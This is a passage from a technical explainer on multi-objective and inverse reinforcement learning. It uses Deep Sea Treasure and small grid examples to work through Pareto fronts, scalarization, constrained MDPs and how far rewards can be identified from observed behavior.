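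In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove that each corner of the polytope of attainable returns belongs to a deterministic policy. They assume discounting and a positive probability of starting in every state. Deep Sea Treasure has a fixed start, so it does not meet the second assumption. They also show that in almost all environments that meet both assumptions, the policies at neighboring corners differ in only one state. The policies at the two ends of the Deep Sea Treasure front can likewise differ only in the starting square, where one goes down and the other goes right. The agent can then reach any point between the two ends by randomizing only in that square.

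Luo and Pappas (2026) find the same geometry in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, which covers agents that care about their average cost per step over an endless run. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Stationary randomized policies can then achieve every result that policies using the whole history can. Each Pareto-optimal corner minimizes a weighted cost in which every weight is strictly positive.

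Convexity guarantees that some weights fit the agent's behavior, even if the agent doesn't use them. Luo and Pappas prove that an agent with any strictly increasing scoring rule for its average costs, linear or not, also ends up on the front. Suppose an agent in Deep Sea Treasure scores a policy by multiplying its expected treasure by the difference between 20 and its expected number of steps. Its best mixture goes for the 124 treasure about 52 percent of the time and averages 65 units in 10.4 steps. An observer who assumes a weighted sum would find that a rate of 6.83 units per step fits this mixture perfectly. But the agent has no fixed exchange rate, and its choice would imply a different rate if the treasures were different.

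Since exact ties are rare, agents that have weights will seldom choose such a mixture. Lu and colleagues add that even with the right weights, a learning algorithm could return any policy on the edge. They propose adding a reward term that favors spreading probability over several actions. This helps an algorithm find more of the front, but an agent trained this way no longer maximizes the original weighted sum.

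### Where the gap remains

Many agents cannot or should not randomize. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, note that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. The front may then be non-convex, in which case linear scalarization methods cannot recover all of it.

Memory can partly replace randomness. For example, an agent might have a single state and three actions, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a total of (4, 4). No weights make this optimal, because whatever the weights, one of the other two actions gives a higher weighted sum. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the first two and get about (5.3, 4.7), which is better on both objectives.

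With a discount factor of 0.3, memory is not enough. Always taking the third action gives about (0.57, 0.57). An agent that starts with the first action can get at most 0.43 on the second objective, and one that starts with the second action is limited in the same way on the first. Always taking the third action is therefore Pareto-optimal among all deterministic policies, with or without memory, but still no weights make it optimal. Röpke and colleagues study this class of policies and stress that memory can improve on stationary deterministic policies and that the front can remain non-convex. In Deep Sea Treasure, memory adds nothing within a run, because the run ends at the first treasure.

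The gap also matters when each run counts by itself. The mixture that averages 50 units in 8.2 steps yields either 1 or 124 units on any single run. Cassimon and colleagues distinguish between users who benefit from the average over many runs and users who benefit from a single run. A traffic light controller runs repeatedly, so its average performance matters, but a search for a good neural network design may run only once. A salvage crew that needs 40 units to pay a debt and has air for 15 steps should take treasure 50, because treasure 1 is too small and treasure 124 is too far away.

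For an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether single runs or averages over many runs matter. The average of its scores over many runs equals the score of its average result, so it never prefers treasure 50 to the better of the two end treasures. If the crew takes 50 because the single run matters, its preferences are not linear, and it is correct that no weights are consistent with its choice.

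Finally, a gap can remain even with random policies if the observer judges them from several starting states at once. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5, where each state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does. The actions give rewards of (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the first state and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the second. An agent that chooses evenly at random in both states expects discounted totals of (8.25, 5.25) when it starts in the first. Another policy would raise these to (8.9, 5.6), but would lower the second total from 3.75 to 3.2 when the agent starts in the other state.

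Lu and colleagues show that no policy improves on the even mixture when both states are considered together, so it is Pareto-optimal in this sense. But no single set of weights makes it optimal from both states, because indifference in the first state requires equal weights, while indifference in the second requires weighting the second objective five times as much as the first. If the observer instead averages over a fixed distribution of starting states, the attainable set is convex again. With both starts equally likely, other policies beat the even mixture on both objectives.

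### What learning algorithms find

Experiments with Deep Sea Treasure study the forward problem: which treasures an agent learns to take under given weights. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state by trial and error. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines the estimates into one score when it chooses an action. They trained it with 11 pairs of weights, in steps of 0.1 from all weight on treasure to all weight on time. When the score was a weighted sum (linear scalarization), seven pairs led the agent to one treasure and the other four led it to another.

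This split follows from the geometry. With the learner's discount factor of 0.9, treasure 124 is worth only 18.6, and its 19 steps carry a time penalty of 8.65 instead of 19. The break-even rate therefore falls from 6.83 to about 2.30, which corresponds to a weight of 0.697 on time. The four settings with time weights from 0.7 to 1 lead to treasure 1, and the other seven lead to 124. Without discounting, two settings would have led to treasure 1 and nine to 124. An observer also needs to know the discount factor. If this agent takes 124, the observer can infer that its rate is at most 2.30, but ignoring discounting would put that limit almost three times as high.

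In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison with newer, standardized software. They used the same 11 weight settings and discount factor, trained with each setting for 400,000 steps, tested the learned policy every 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten trials.

They compared linear scalarization with two alternatives. Chebyshev scalarization measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each distance by a weight and chooses the option whose largest weighted distance is smallest. Pareto Q-learning doesn't use weights. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed it in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014) to store every vector return that no other known return beats, so that a single run can learn the whole front. The table shows how many of the ten treasures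 each method found in the three studies.

| Method | Van Moffaert and colleagues | Van Moffaert and Nowé | Shah and Jeewa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarization | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chebyshev scalarization | 8 | – | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | – | 10 | 9 |

Linear scalarization found treasures 1 and 124 every time. The other eight treasures are not optimal for any weights, so more training or a finer grid of weights would not have helped. Shah and Jeewa suggest that scalarization functions may be biased toward certain regions, but the linear function's result can be explained without any bias in learning.

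Chebyshev scalarization can in principle select unsupported points, but it found eight treasures in one study and only three in another. Van Moffaert and Nowé explain that its scores lack the additivity across steps that Q-learning requires, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy. With weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, Van Moffaert and colleagues found that the linear learner always took the treasure worth 124, while the Chebyshev learner arrived at six different treasures. An observer who knew that an agent had learned this way could not infer its weights from its choice, because the same weights can produce several choices.

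Pareto Q-learning correctly left out treasure 24 in Shah and Jeewa's experiment, though they count the omission as a failure. With their discount factor of 0.9, treasure 24 is worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46, while treasure 16 is worth 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13, so treasure 16 is better on both objectives. The discounted front has only nine points, and the algorithm found all of them.

A method can score high on hypervolume, a common summary measure, while finding little of the front. Hypervolume is the area that the results cover, measured from a chosen reference point. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, linear scalarization reached 97 percent of the true front's hypervolume with two treasures. The same two treasures cover 66 percent of that hypervolume when it is measured from the reference point of Van Moffaert and colleagues, who scored results without discounting.

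Most environments are less extreme. Cassimon and colleagues designed a version in which the submarine accelerates and burns fuel, with fuel as a third objective. Its front has 25 points, not counting a submarine that never moves, and 9 of them lie inside the convex hull, so no weights explain them. Shah and Jeewa also tested a game in which an agent collects colored shapes in four rooms. Linear scalarization found more undominated results there than Chebyshev scalarization, but the game's true front is unknown, so nobody can say how many points both methods missed.

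## An agent that keeps one objective within a limit

An agent in Deep Sea Treasure that collects 50 units of treasure in 14 steps may be following one of several rules. For example, it may take as much treasure as it can within a fixed number of steps, or look for the result closest to some ideal. These rules can explain its behavior, but no weighted sum of treasure and speed can. Each rule has its own unknown numbers, such as the step limit, and an observer can sometimes recover them even though the agent has no exchange rate between treasure and speed.

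### A limit on steps

Suppose the agent takes the most valuable treasure it can reach within B steps. It chose the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 steps, so B is at least 14. It passed up the one worth 74, which takes 17 steps, so B is below 17. The observer cannot narrow this further, because no treasure is 15 or 16 steps away. This agent has no exchange rate between treasure and steps for the observer to find, because it gains nothing from saving a step within the limit and would not exceed the limit for any amount of treasure.

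The observer also has to assume which objective has the limit. An agent that wants to collect a required amount of treasure in as few steps as possible also chooses 50 if it needs more than 24 units and no more than 50. The salvage crew with a debt of 40 units and air for 15 steps fits both descriptions.

A good fit is weak evidence that the agent has a limit, because every Pareto-optimal choice fits some limit. The observer can set B to the number of steps the agent took. Every larger treasure takes longer to reach, so the agent could not have collected it within B steps. Only a wasteful run, such as one that collects 24 units in 15 steps, would rule out a limit.

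### The price of a limit

The standard model of such an agent is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the ordinary model, each with a threshold. The agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping each expected total cost at or below its threshold. In Deep Sea Treasure, the treasure is the reward, each step costs 1, and the threshold is B. The limit applies to the average number of steps, so an agent that randomizes can take more than B steps on some runs.

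With B = 14, the best policy goes for treasure 124 with probability 13/18, or 72 percent, and for treasure 1 otherwise. It averages 14 steps and 89.8 units. Raising B by one step would add 123/18, or about 6.83, units to that average, which is the limit's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier. If the agent had no limit but lost 6.83 units for each step, no policy would score higher than this one.

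The shadow price is the same for every B strictly between 1 and 19 because the front is a straight line. An agent with B = 4 takes treasure 124 one time in six, and an agent with B = 18 takes it 17 times in 18. An observer who fits a weighted sum to either agent gets the exact rate, 6.83. This rate contains no information about the limit, which the observer has to read from the average number of steps.

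A penalty of 6.83 units per step also cannot replace the limit, because always taking treasure 124 then scores as well as the mixture, even though its 19 steps exceed the limit. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that every policy that is optimal under the limits is also optimal for the reward minus the penalties, but a policy that is optimal for the reward minus the penalties may not be optimal under the limits. The two problems have the same solution if the agent's score also includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique.

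This is also why engineers struggle to reach a target by adjusting weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output doesn't necessarily double a plant's output. In Deep Sea Treasure, no rate reliably produces an average of 14 steps, because the best run jumps from 19 steps to 1 at the break-even rate.

A limit on the average is a poor model of an air supply, since the agent with B = 14 takes 19 steps in 72 percent of its runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a limit soft. A limit is hard if the threshold equals the lowest cost of any possible run, because then no run can exceed it. If only steps after the 14th have a cost and the threshold is zero, the agent takes treasure 50 every time, even if it can randomize.

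Shadow prices are not always unique. If the treasure at 14 steps held 100 units, the front would have a corner there. An agent with B = 14 would lose about 7.6 units if the limit fell by one step and gain 4.8 if it rose by one, and any price between these two values is a valid multiplier. A weighted-sum agent would take that treasure at any rate in the same range. With the usual treasures, the shadow price is also not unique at B = 19, where any value from 0 to 6.83 is valid.

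Overlapping limits have a similar effect. If each step burns 2 liters of fuel and the agent may use at most 14 steps and 28 liters on average, the two limits are equivalent. The weight on a step plus twice the weight on a liter must equal 6.83, but nothing determines how that total is split between them.

### Distance from a reference point

Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point, can also explain the choice of 50, since it can select any of the ten treasures. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that nonlinear rules can express more than a weighted sum.

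Let the reference point be (124, −1), the best available value of each objective, and let q be the weight on treasure divided by the weight on time. An option with treasure T and s steps then has weighted shortfalls of q × (124 − T) in treasure and s − 1 in time. For treasure 50, these are 74q and 13. Treasure 24 has a smaller time shortfall of 12, so the agent prefers 50 only if treasure 24's other shortfall, 100q, is at least 13. Treasure 74 has a time shortfall of 16, so the agent prefers 50 to it only if treasure 50's shortfall of 74q is at most 16. The remaining treasures don't narrow the range further, so q lies between 0.13 and about 0.22.

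If the reference point is (200, 0), treasure 50 falls short by 150 units and 14 steps. The same two comparisons now require 176q ≥ 14 and 150q ≤ 17, so q lies between about 0.08 and 0.11. This range does not overlap the previous one, although the agent, the options and the choice are the same. With a reference of 1,000 units and no steps, the range would be about 0.014 to 0.018. The recovered weight therefore depends on the assumed rule as much as on the agent. An observer who recovers a weight under one reference point and uses it with another can make wrong predictions. At q = 0.10, an agent with the reference (200, 0) takes treasure 50, while one with the reference (124, −1) takes treasure 16.

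Even with the right reference point, q is not the rate at which an agent trades treasure for time. With the first reference point, agents with q = 0.15 and q = 0.20 both take treasure 50. At q = 0.15, the weighted shortfalls of that choice are 11.1 for treasure and 13 for time. Only the larger shortfall counts, so saving a step would improve the score, but ten more units of treasure would not. At q = 0.20, the shortfalls are 14.8 and 13, so more treasure would improve the score, but saving a step would not.

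### Strict priority

An agent may also put one objective first and use the other only to break ties. Hayes and colleagues observe that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical or moral issues with economic outcomes in one score. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent that puts treasure first takes treasure 124 by the fastest route, and an agent that puts time first takes treasure 1. An agent of this kind would take treasure 50 only if its first priority were to stay within a number of steps, which is the limit rule.

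With finitely many options, an agent that gives one objective strict priority makes the same choices as one that gives it a large enough weight. The weight is large enough if the smallest possible gain on the first objective outweighs the largest possible loss on the second. The treasures differ by at least 1 unit and their fastest routes by at most 18 steps, so a treasure weight more than 18 times the time weight is enough. In fact, any treasure weight above 0.146 times the time weight makes the agent take treasure 124. An observer who sees that choice learns only this lower bound, and strict priority is one of many explanations consistent with it.

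The same holds for an agent that never touches lava. If it walks ten extra steps to avoid a lava cell, entering that cell must be at least as bad for the agent as taking ten extra steps. A longer detour would raise this lower bound, but no finite detour could show that the agent would accept one of any length.

A smooth front, such as the quarter circle from the earlier example, removes this ambiguity. An agent that gives the first objective strict priority chooses the end point (1, 0), and no finite ratio of weights imitates this, because any positive weight on the second objective would move the best point away from the end. But there are also no ties for the second objective to break, so the observer cannot distinguish this agent from one that doesn't care about the second objective at all.

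### What happens when the treasures double

Changing the environment can distinguish between rules that lead to the same choice. Suppose every treasure doubles in value and the distances stay the same. The table compares five agents, the first four of which took treasure 50 before the change.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most treasure within 15 steps | 50 in 14 steps | 100 in 14 steps |
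| Fewest steps for at least 40 units | 50 in 14 steps | 48 in 13 steps |
| Chebyshev, q = 0.15, reference stays at (124, −1) | 50 in 14 steps | 48 in 13 steps |
| Chebyshev, q = 0.15, reference moves to (248, −1) | 50 in 14 steps | 148 in 17 steps |
| Weighted sum, 10 units per step | 1 in 1 step | 248 in 19 steps |

The agent with a step limit keeps its route because the limit does not depend on the treasures. The weighted-sum agent switches because the break-even rate doubles from 6.83 to 13.67, which is above its own rate of 10. An agent with a rate of 5 would take the farthest treasure both times.

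Doubling the treasures is not enough to show that an agent has a limit, because a Chebyshev agent with q = 0.20 and a fixed reference also stays at 14 steps. It also doesn't reveal whether a limit is 14, 15 or 16. Adding a treasure of 60 units at 15 steps would help narrow this down, since only an agent with a limit of at least 15 could take it.

After the doubling, even an exact shadow price can lead to a wrong prediction. An agent that may average 14 steps still goes for the farthest treasure 72 percent of the time, but its shadow price rises from 6.83 to 13.67. An observer who had taken 6.83 as the agent's own exchange rate would now expect it to go for the farthest treasure every time.

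### Known limits and unknown weights

In constrained inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the agent's limits and tries to infer its reward. A binding limit, one the agent uses up completely, can reduce an exact answer to a bound. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. The agent's score includes a bonus for randomness, so without a limit it would take the better action 88 percent of the time. When a limit caps that action at 75 percent, the agent takes it exactly 75 percent of the time.

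With this bonus, an observer who ignores the limit infers that the rewards differ by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, when the true difference is 2. An observer who accounts for the limit learns only that the difference is at least 1.10. A difference of 20 would have produced the same behavior.

An observer with a list of objectives can still recover the reward exactly, including its scale, from the agent's behavior if two conditions hold. The agent's score must include a known bonus for randomness of the kind in the example, and no combination of the objectives, other than one that is zero everywhere, may equal a potential-shaping term plus a combination of the limited costs. The reward also determines the weights if no objective is a combination of the others.

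The condition fails when the same quantity is both an objective and subject to a limit. Suppose an agent in Deep Sea Treasure dislikes delay and also has an average limit of 14 steps. The amount of treasure it would give up to save a step, plus the shadow price of the limit, must equal 6.83, so the observer learns only that the first amount is at most 6.83. An agent that would give up 2 units of treasure to save a step chooses the same mixture as one that doesn't mind delay.

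The paper also shows that, under similar assumptions, the inferred rewards predict the agent's behavior for all thresholds and for small changes in the transition probabilities if and only if the observer has found the true reward up to a constant. A test used a grid with 36 cells, where the agent earned 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere, and two limits restricted how often it could enter certain areas. The observer knew the agent's visit frequencies exactly. One model allowed rewards only in the 20 cells on the boundary, which satisfies the condition, and the other allowed them in all 36 cells, which does not. The table shows how far the policies based on the inferred rewards scored below the agent's own policy.

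| Inferred reward | Same limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary cells, limits taken into account | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |
| All cells, limits taken into account | less than 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Boundary cells, limits ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All cells, limits ignored | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the method that ignored the limits had a reward for every cell, so it could represent the limits as penalties. It came close to the agent's score while the limits applied. When they no longer applied, the penalties remained, and this reward gave the worst result of the four.

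### Unknown limits

The reverse problem is to infer the limits. Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of rewards and limits can produce the same behavior, so most methods assume that the observer knows the reward. For example, if an agent averages 14 steps, its limit is at least 14. To conclude that the limit is exactly 14, the observer must know that the agent wanted more treasure and could have got it with more steps.

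Even when the reward is known, several limits may fit the agent's behavior. For example, a limit of 15 steps and a ban on the squares that hold treasures 74 and 124 explain the choice of 50 equally well. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a feasible set of constraints, the counterpart of the consistent set of weights. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), methods choose among the possible constraints by looking for the smallest set that makes the observed behavior most likely. This set is not guaranteed to match the agent's real constraints.

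Some of this ambiguity remains no matter how many safe runs the observer sees. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a driver who avoids the trees in a forest. The failure states are those in which the car has hit a tree, and a larger set adds the states in which a crash has become inevitable, such as driving fast a few meters from a trunk. A driver never crashes if and only if they never enter the larger set. Avoiding the failure states and avoiding the larger set are therefore constraints that allow the same behavior, and the same policies are best under both for any reward.

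Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a standard inference method recovers the larger set. That set depends on the car as well as on the trees, because a car with better brakes can avoid a crash from more states. The old constraint would therefore rule out some safe driving if the brakes were improved, and would allow states from which the car can no longer stop in time if they were worse.

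An observer can learn more about a shared limit by watching agents with different aims, because they test different parts of it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses drivers whose rewards the observer doesn't know. If the limits apply to averages, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, so the observer can find safe behavior for a new task without knowing the drivers' rewards. These mixtures form a region that is certainly safe, but the true limits may lie well outside it.

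Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer the limits and the weights together. They simulated walks across a grid by two kinds of agents. One preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Their algorithm sorted 20 unlabeled walks into two groups, estimated weights for each group, and treated every cell that no walk had entered as possibly forbidden. It recovered each group's preferred terrain and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some dry cells that no agent had happened to visit.

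The algorithm adds a ban only if the ban improves its explanation of the walks by a set threshold. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm treats a cell that the agents merely dislike as forbidden. In their simulation, more data would eventually fix this, because the agents choose somewhat at random and so eventually enter every cell they can reach. An agent that always takes its best route would never enter a disliked cell if a better route existed, so an observer could never learn by watching it whether the cell was forbidden.

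## A grid world in which the whole reward is unknown

So far the observer has had a list of objectives, such as treasure and steps. Ng and Russell do not assume such a list in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy, and tries to recover a separate reward for each state.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 repeats one of their tests. The agent starts in the lower left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and heads for the upper right corner, where it stays. At each step it chooses one of four directions, but it has a 30 percent chance of moving in a random direction instead. The observer has to find the reward for each of the 25 squares.

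### The condition for an optimal policy

Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes a. To keep the notation short, we call the agent's chosen action a1 in every state, even if it is "up" in one square and "right" in another.

The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from there on if the agent always takes a1. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of the next one:

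V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. As in the six-cell grid, it is enough to check single departures, in which the agent takes another action a once and then returns to a1. It collects the same reward in the present state either way, so only the value of the next state matters. The chosen action is at least as good everywhere if P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every entry. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

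(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry, for every action a.

In the 5 by 5 grid, 24 squares with three rejected moves each give 72 inequalities.

A corridor with three states in a row is small enough to solve by hand. The agent can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It always steps right, so it ends up staying in state 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three values are V3 = 10R3, V2 = R2 + 9R3 and V1 = R1 + 0.9R2 + 8.1R3. The condition becomes

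state 1: −R1 + 0.1R2 + 0.9R3 ≥ 0

state 2: −R1 − 0.9R2 + 1.9R3 ≥ 0

state 3: −R2 + R3 ≥ 0.

The inequality for state 2 follows from the other two, so the observer learns that state 3 is at least as good as state 2 and that R1 is at most 0.1R2 + 0.9R3. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all satisfy both conditions. The agent walks through the middle state whether its reward is zero or almost as high as the end state's.

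### How the tie-breaker picks the answer

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and suggest heuristics for choosing one reward function from the many that fit. They limit the size of each reward and prefer a function under which the chosen action beats the best rejected action by a large margin, summed over all states. They subtract a penalty from this sum, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favors rewards that are small or zero. A linear program can then find the reward function.

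In the corridor, the three margins add up to −2R1 − 1.8R2 + 3.8R3. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns the following.

| Penalty λ | Returned reward (R1, R2, R3) |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) |

The agent's behavior is the same in all four rows. With λ at 1.9, the middle state's reward appears to be halfway between the other two, and with λ at 4 the agent appears to want nothing. The program also returns the same rewards whether the agent's true reward is (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0.9, 1), because the policy is its only information about the agent.

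Shaz-5 reports recovering a reward for the 5 by 5 grid that closely approximated the true one. This is weak evidence that behavior reveals rewards, because a different true reward with the same optimal policy would have led to the same recovered reward. If the true reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, the match was close because the method's preference for zeros and large margins favors rewards of that form.

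The margin rule can even score the true reward lower than other rewards. If only the goal has a reward, then by symmetry "up" and "right" are equally good on the diagonal from start to goal. A policy that always goes up there doesn't reveal this tie, and the rule scores rewards higher for making "up" strictly better.

### Changes that leave the behavior alone

Adding a constant to every entry of the reward makes no difference in the corridor, because the coefficients in each inequality sum to zero. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number makes no difference either. Amin and Singh remove both ambiguities by shifting and rescaling each reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They call these ambiguities representational because rewards that differ only in these ways lead to the same behavior in every environment.

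Apart from constant rewards, two families of rewards then remain possible in the corridor. One is (0, x, 1), with x from 0 to 1, and the other is (y, 0, 1), with y from 0 to 0.9. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity experimental because watching the agent in other environments can reduce it.

Adding the same constant to every step's reward is harmless only if the run never ends. Suppose the run ends in state 3, the step from the middle to state 3 earns 10 points, and every other step earns nothing. Going straight to state 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If every step earned 2 extra points, going straight there would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, but waiting at the start forever would be worth 20, so the agent would never finish.

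Potential shaping changes the rewards without this side effect. The observer picks any number Φ for each state, with Φ = 0 at the finish, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. The table shows two examples.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = 5 at the start, 20 in the middle | Shaped with Φ = 9 at the start, 10 in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
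| Start to middle | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −15.5 | −1.9 |
| Middle to finish | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Potentials of 5 and 20 leave the ranking of the agent's policies unchanged, even though the agent now seems to favor the middle and dislike finishing. Going straight to the finish is worth 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4, and waiting forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. Both totals are 5 lower than before because, on every run, the potential that the agent gains by entering a state cancels the potential that it loses by leaving, and only the potential of the starting state remains.

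The two states have values of 9 and 10 under the best policy. Shaping the reward with these values as potentials removes the reward for finishing and leaves only penalties for waiting and turning back. An observer who described this agent as having no goal and only disliking wrong moves would predict its behavior perfectly.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell introduced shaping to give a learner extra guidance without changing what it should learn. They also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

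Once the environment is fixed, many more changes are safe. Paying the agent up to 1.9 points for turning back from the middle would not make it turn back, and fining it 1,000 points for turning back would not change its route either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the changes of this kind. Assign any number Ψ to each state as its new value. Then choose rewards so that

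expected reward + γ × expected Ψ(next state)

equals Ψ(present state) for the best actions and is smaller for all others. Every reward with the same best actions arises in this way, including all the shaped and rescaled ones.

Ng and Russell's rewards depend only on the current state, which rules out most shaping because the shaping term usually depends on the next state too. In the never-ending corridor, state 1 leads to states 1 and 2, and state 2 leads to states 1 and 3. A shaping term that depends only on the current state must therefore give all three states the same potential, which only adds a constant to the reward. But the observer assumes that the reward has this form, and the agent's behavior provides no evidence for that assumption.

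### Rewards built from known features

Abbeel and Ng instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w1f1 + … + wkfk. Substituting this into Ng and Russell's condition turns every inequality on the rewards into an inequality on the weights, which again defines a half-space in weight space. Suppose that state 1 of the never-ending corridor has shade, state 3 has water, and the agent cares about nothing else. The rewards are then (w_shade, 0, w_water), and the three inequalities reduce to w_water ≥ 0 and w_shade ≤ 0.9 × w_water. The middle state's reward is now fixed at 0, and the only unknown left is how much the agent values shade relative to water.

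The saving is greater in larger environments. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the grid has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells but only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 × 16 cells. Their method needed even fewer demonstrations when they specified which blocks had a reward.

Even with fewer unknowns, the answer may not be unique, so Abbeel and Ng also use a maximum-margin rule. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is small enough.

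This rule can return weights that have little to do with the expert's own. For example, the agent that chose Q = (8, 6) over P = (10, 2) and R = (3, 9) showed that its exchange rate was between 0.6 and 2. With P and R on the list, the margin is widest at a rate of 1, so the rule returns 1 whether the agent's actual rate is 0.7 or 1.9. P and R tie at that rate, so moving Q slightly would not change the result.

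Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate each style. The weights often made sense. For example, a collision had a weight of −0.08 for the careful style and 0.23 for the style that aimed to hit other cars.

In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane for the whole two minutes and ignored other cars. The algorithm gave the right lane a weight of −0.51, the left lane −0.28, and driving off the road on either side about −0.01. Staying in the middle lane can't show how the driver would rank the alternatives, so these weights aren't evidence that the driver would rather leave the road than use the right lane.

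Even the sizes of the lane weights are partly arbitrary. The car is always in exactly one of five positions, counting the two sides of the road. On an endless drive, adding the same number to all five weights therefore doesn't change the optimal behavior. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### When a weight on progress disappears

Restricting the reward to known features rules out shaping only if no combination of those features is itself a shaping term. Designers often add such terms on purpose. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues call reward shaping a well-established way to improve learning speed and performance.

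Suppose the agent in the corridor with a finish has two objectives, prize money and "progress toward the goal". The designer measures progress as γΦ(next) − Φ(present), where Φ is minus the number of steps left, so the potentials at the start, middle and finish are −2, −1 and 0. Stepping from the start to the middle earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and stepping from the middle to the finish earns 1. Even waiting at the start earns 0.2, because discounting makes the remaining distance count for less.

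| Policy | Discounted progress from the start |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |
| Wait forever | 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 |
| Walk back and forth forever | (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.81) = 2 |

Every policy makes the same total progress, so the weight on progress cancels out when the agent compares policies, as the weight on a fixed toll does. The weight could be zero, a million or negative, and the agent would still go straight to the finish to collect the prize. Changing the transition probabilities wouldn't help the observer recover the weight either, as long as the discount factor and the potentials stay the same.

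The result depends on the exact definition of progress. If the designer forgets the discount factor and counts 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step back, going straight to the finish earns 1.9 and waiting earns nothing, so the weight affects the agent's choice. The same happens if the designer keeps the discount factor but measures closeness with potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The finish then has a potential of 2 instead of zero, so going straight there earns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and waiting earns nothing.

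If the designer adds a separate shaping term to each existing objective, every policy's vector return shifts by the same amount. The Pareto front moves without changing shape, so the observer can recover the exchange rates just as well as without shaping.

### What other data leave open

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by which rewards remain indistinguishable under each, even with unlimited observations. Unlike Ng and Russell, they let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an action can have several outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another does not change the agent's behavior as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

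| What the observer knows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Expected return of every action in every state | How an action's reward divides among its outcomes |
| Policy of a softmax agent with known temperature | The division among outcomes, and shaping |
| Policy of an optimal agent, including all tied actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps out of reach |
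| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps out of reach |
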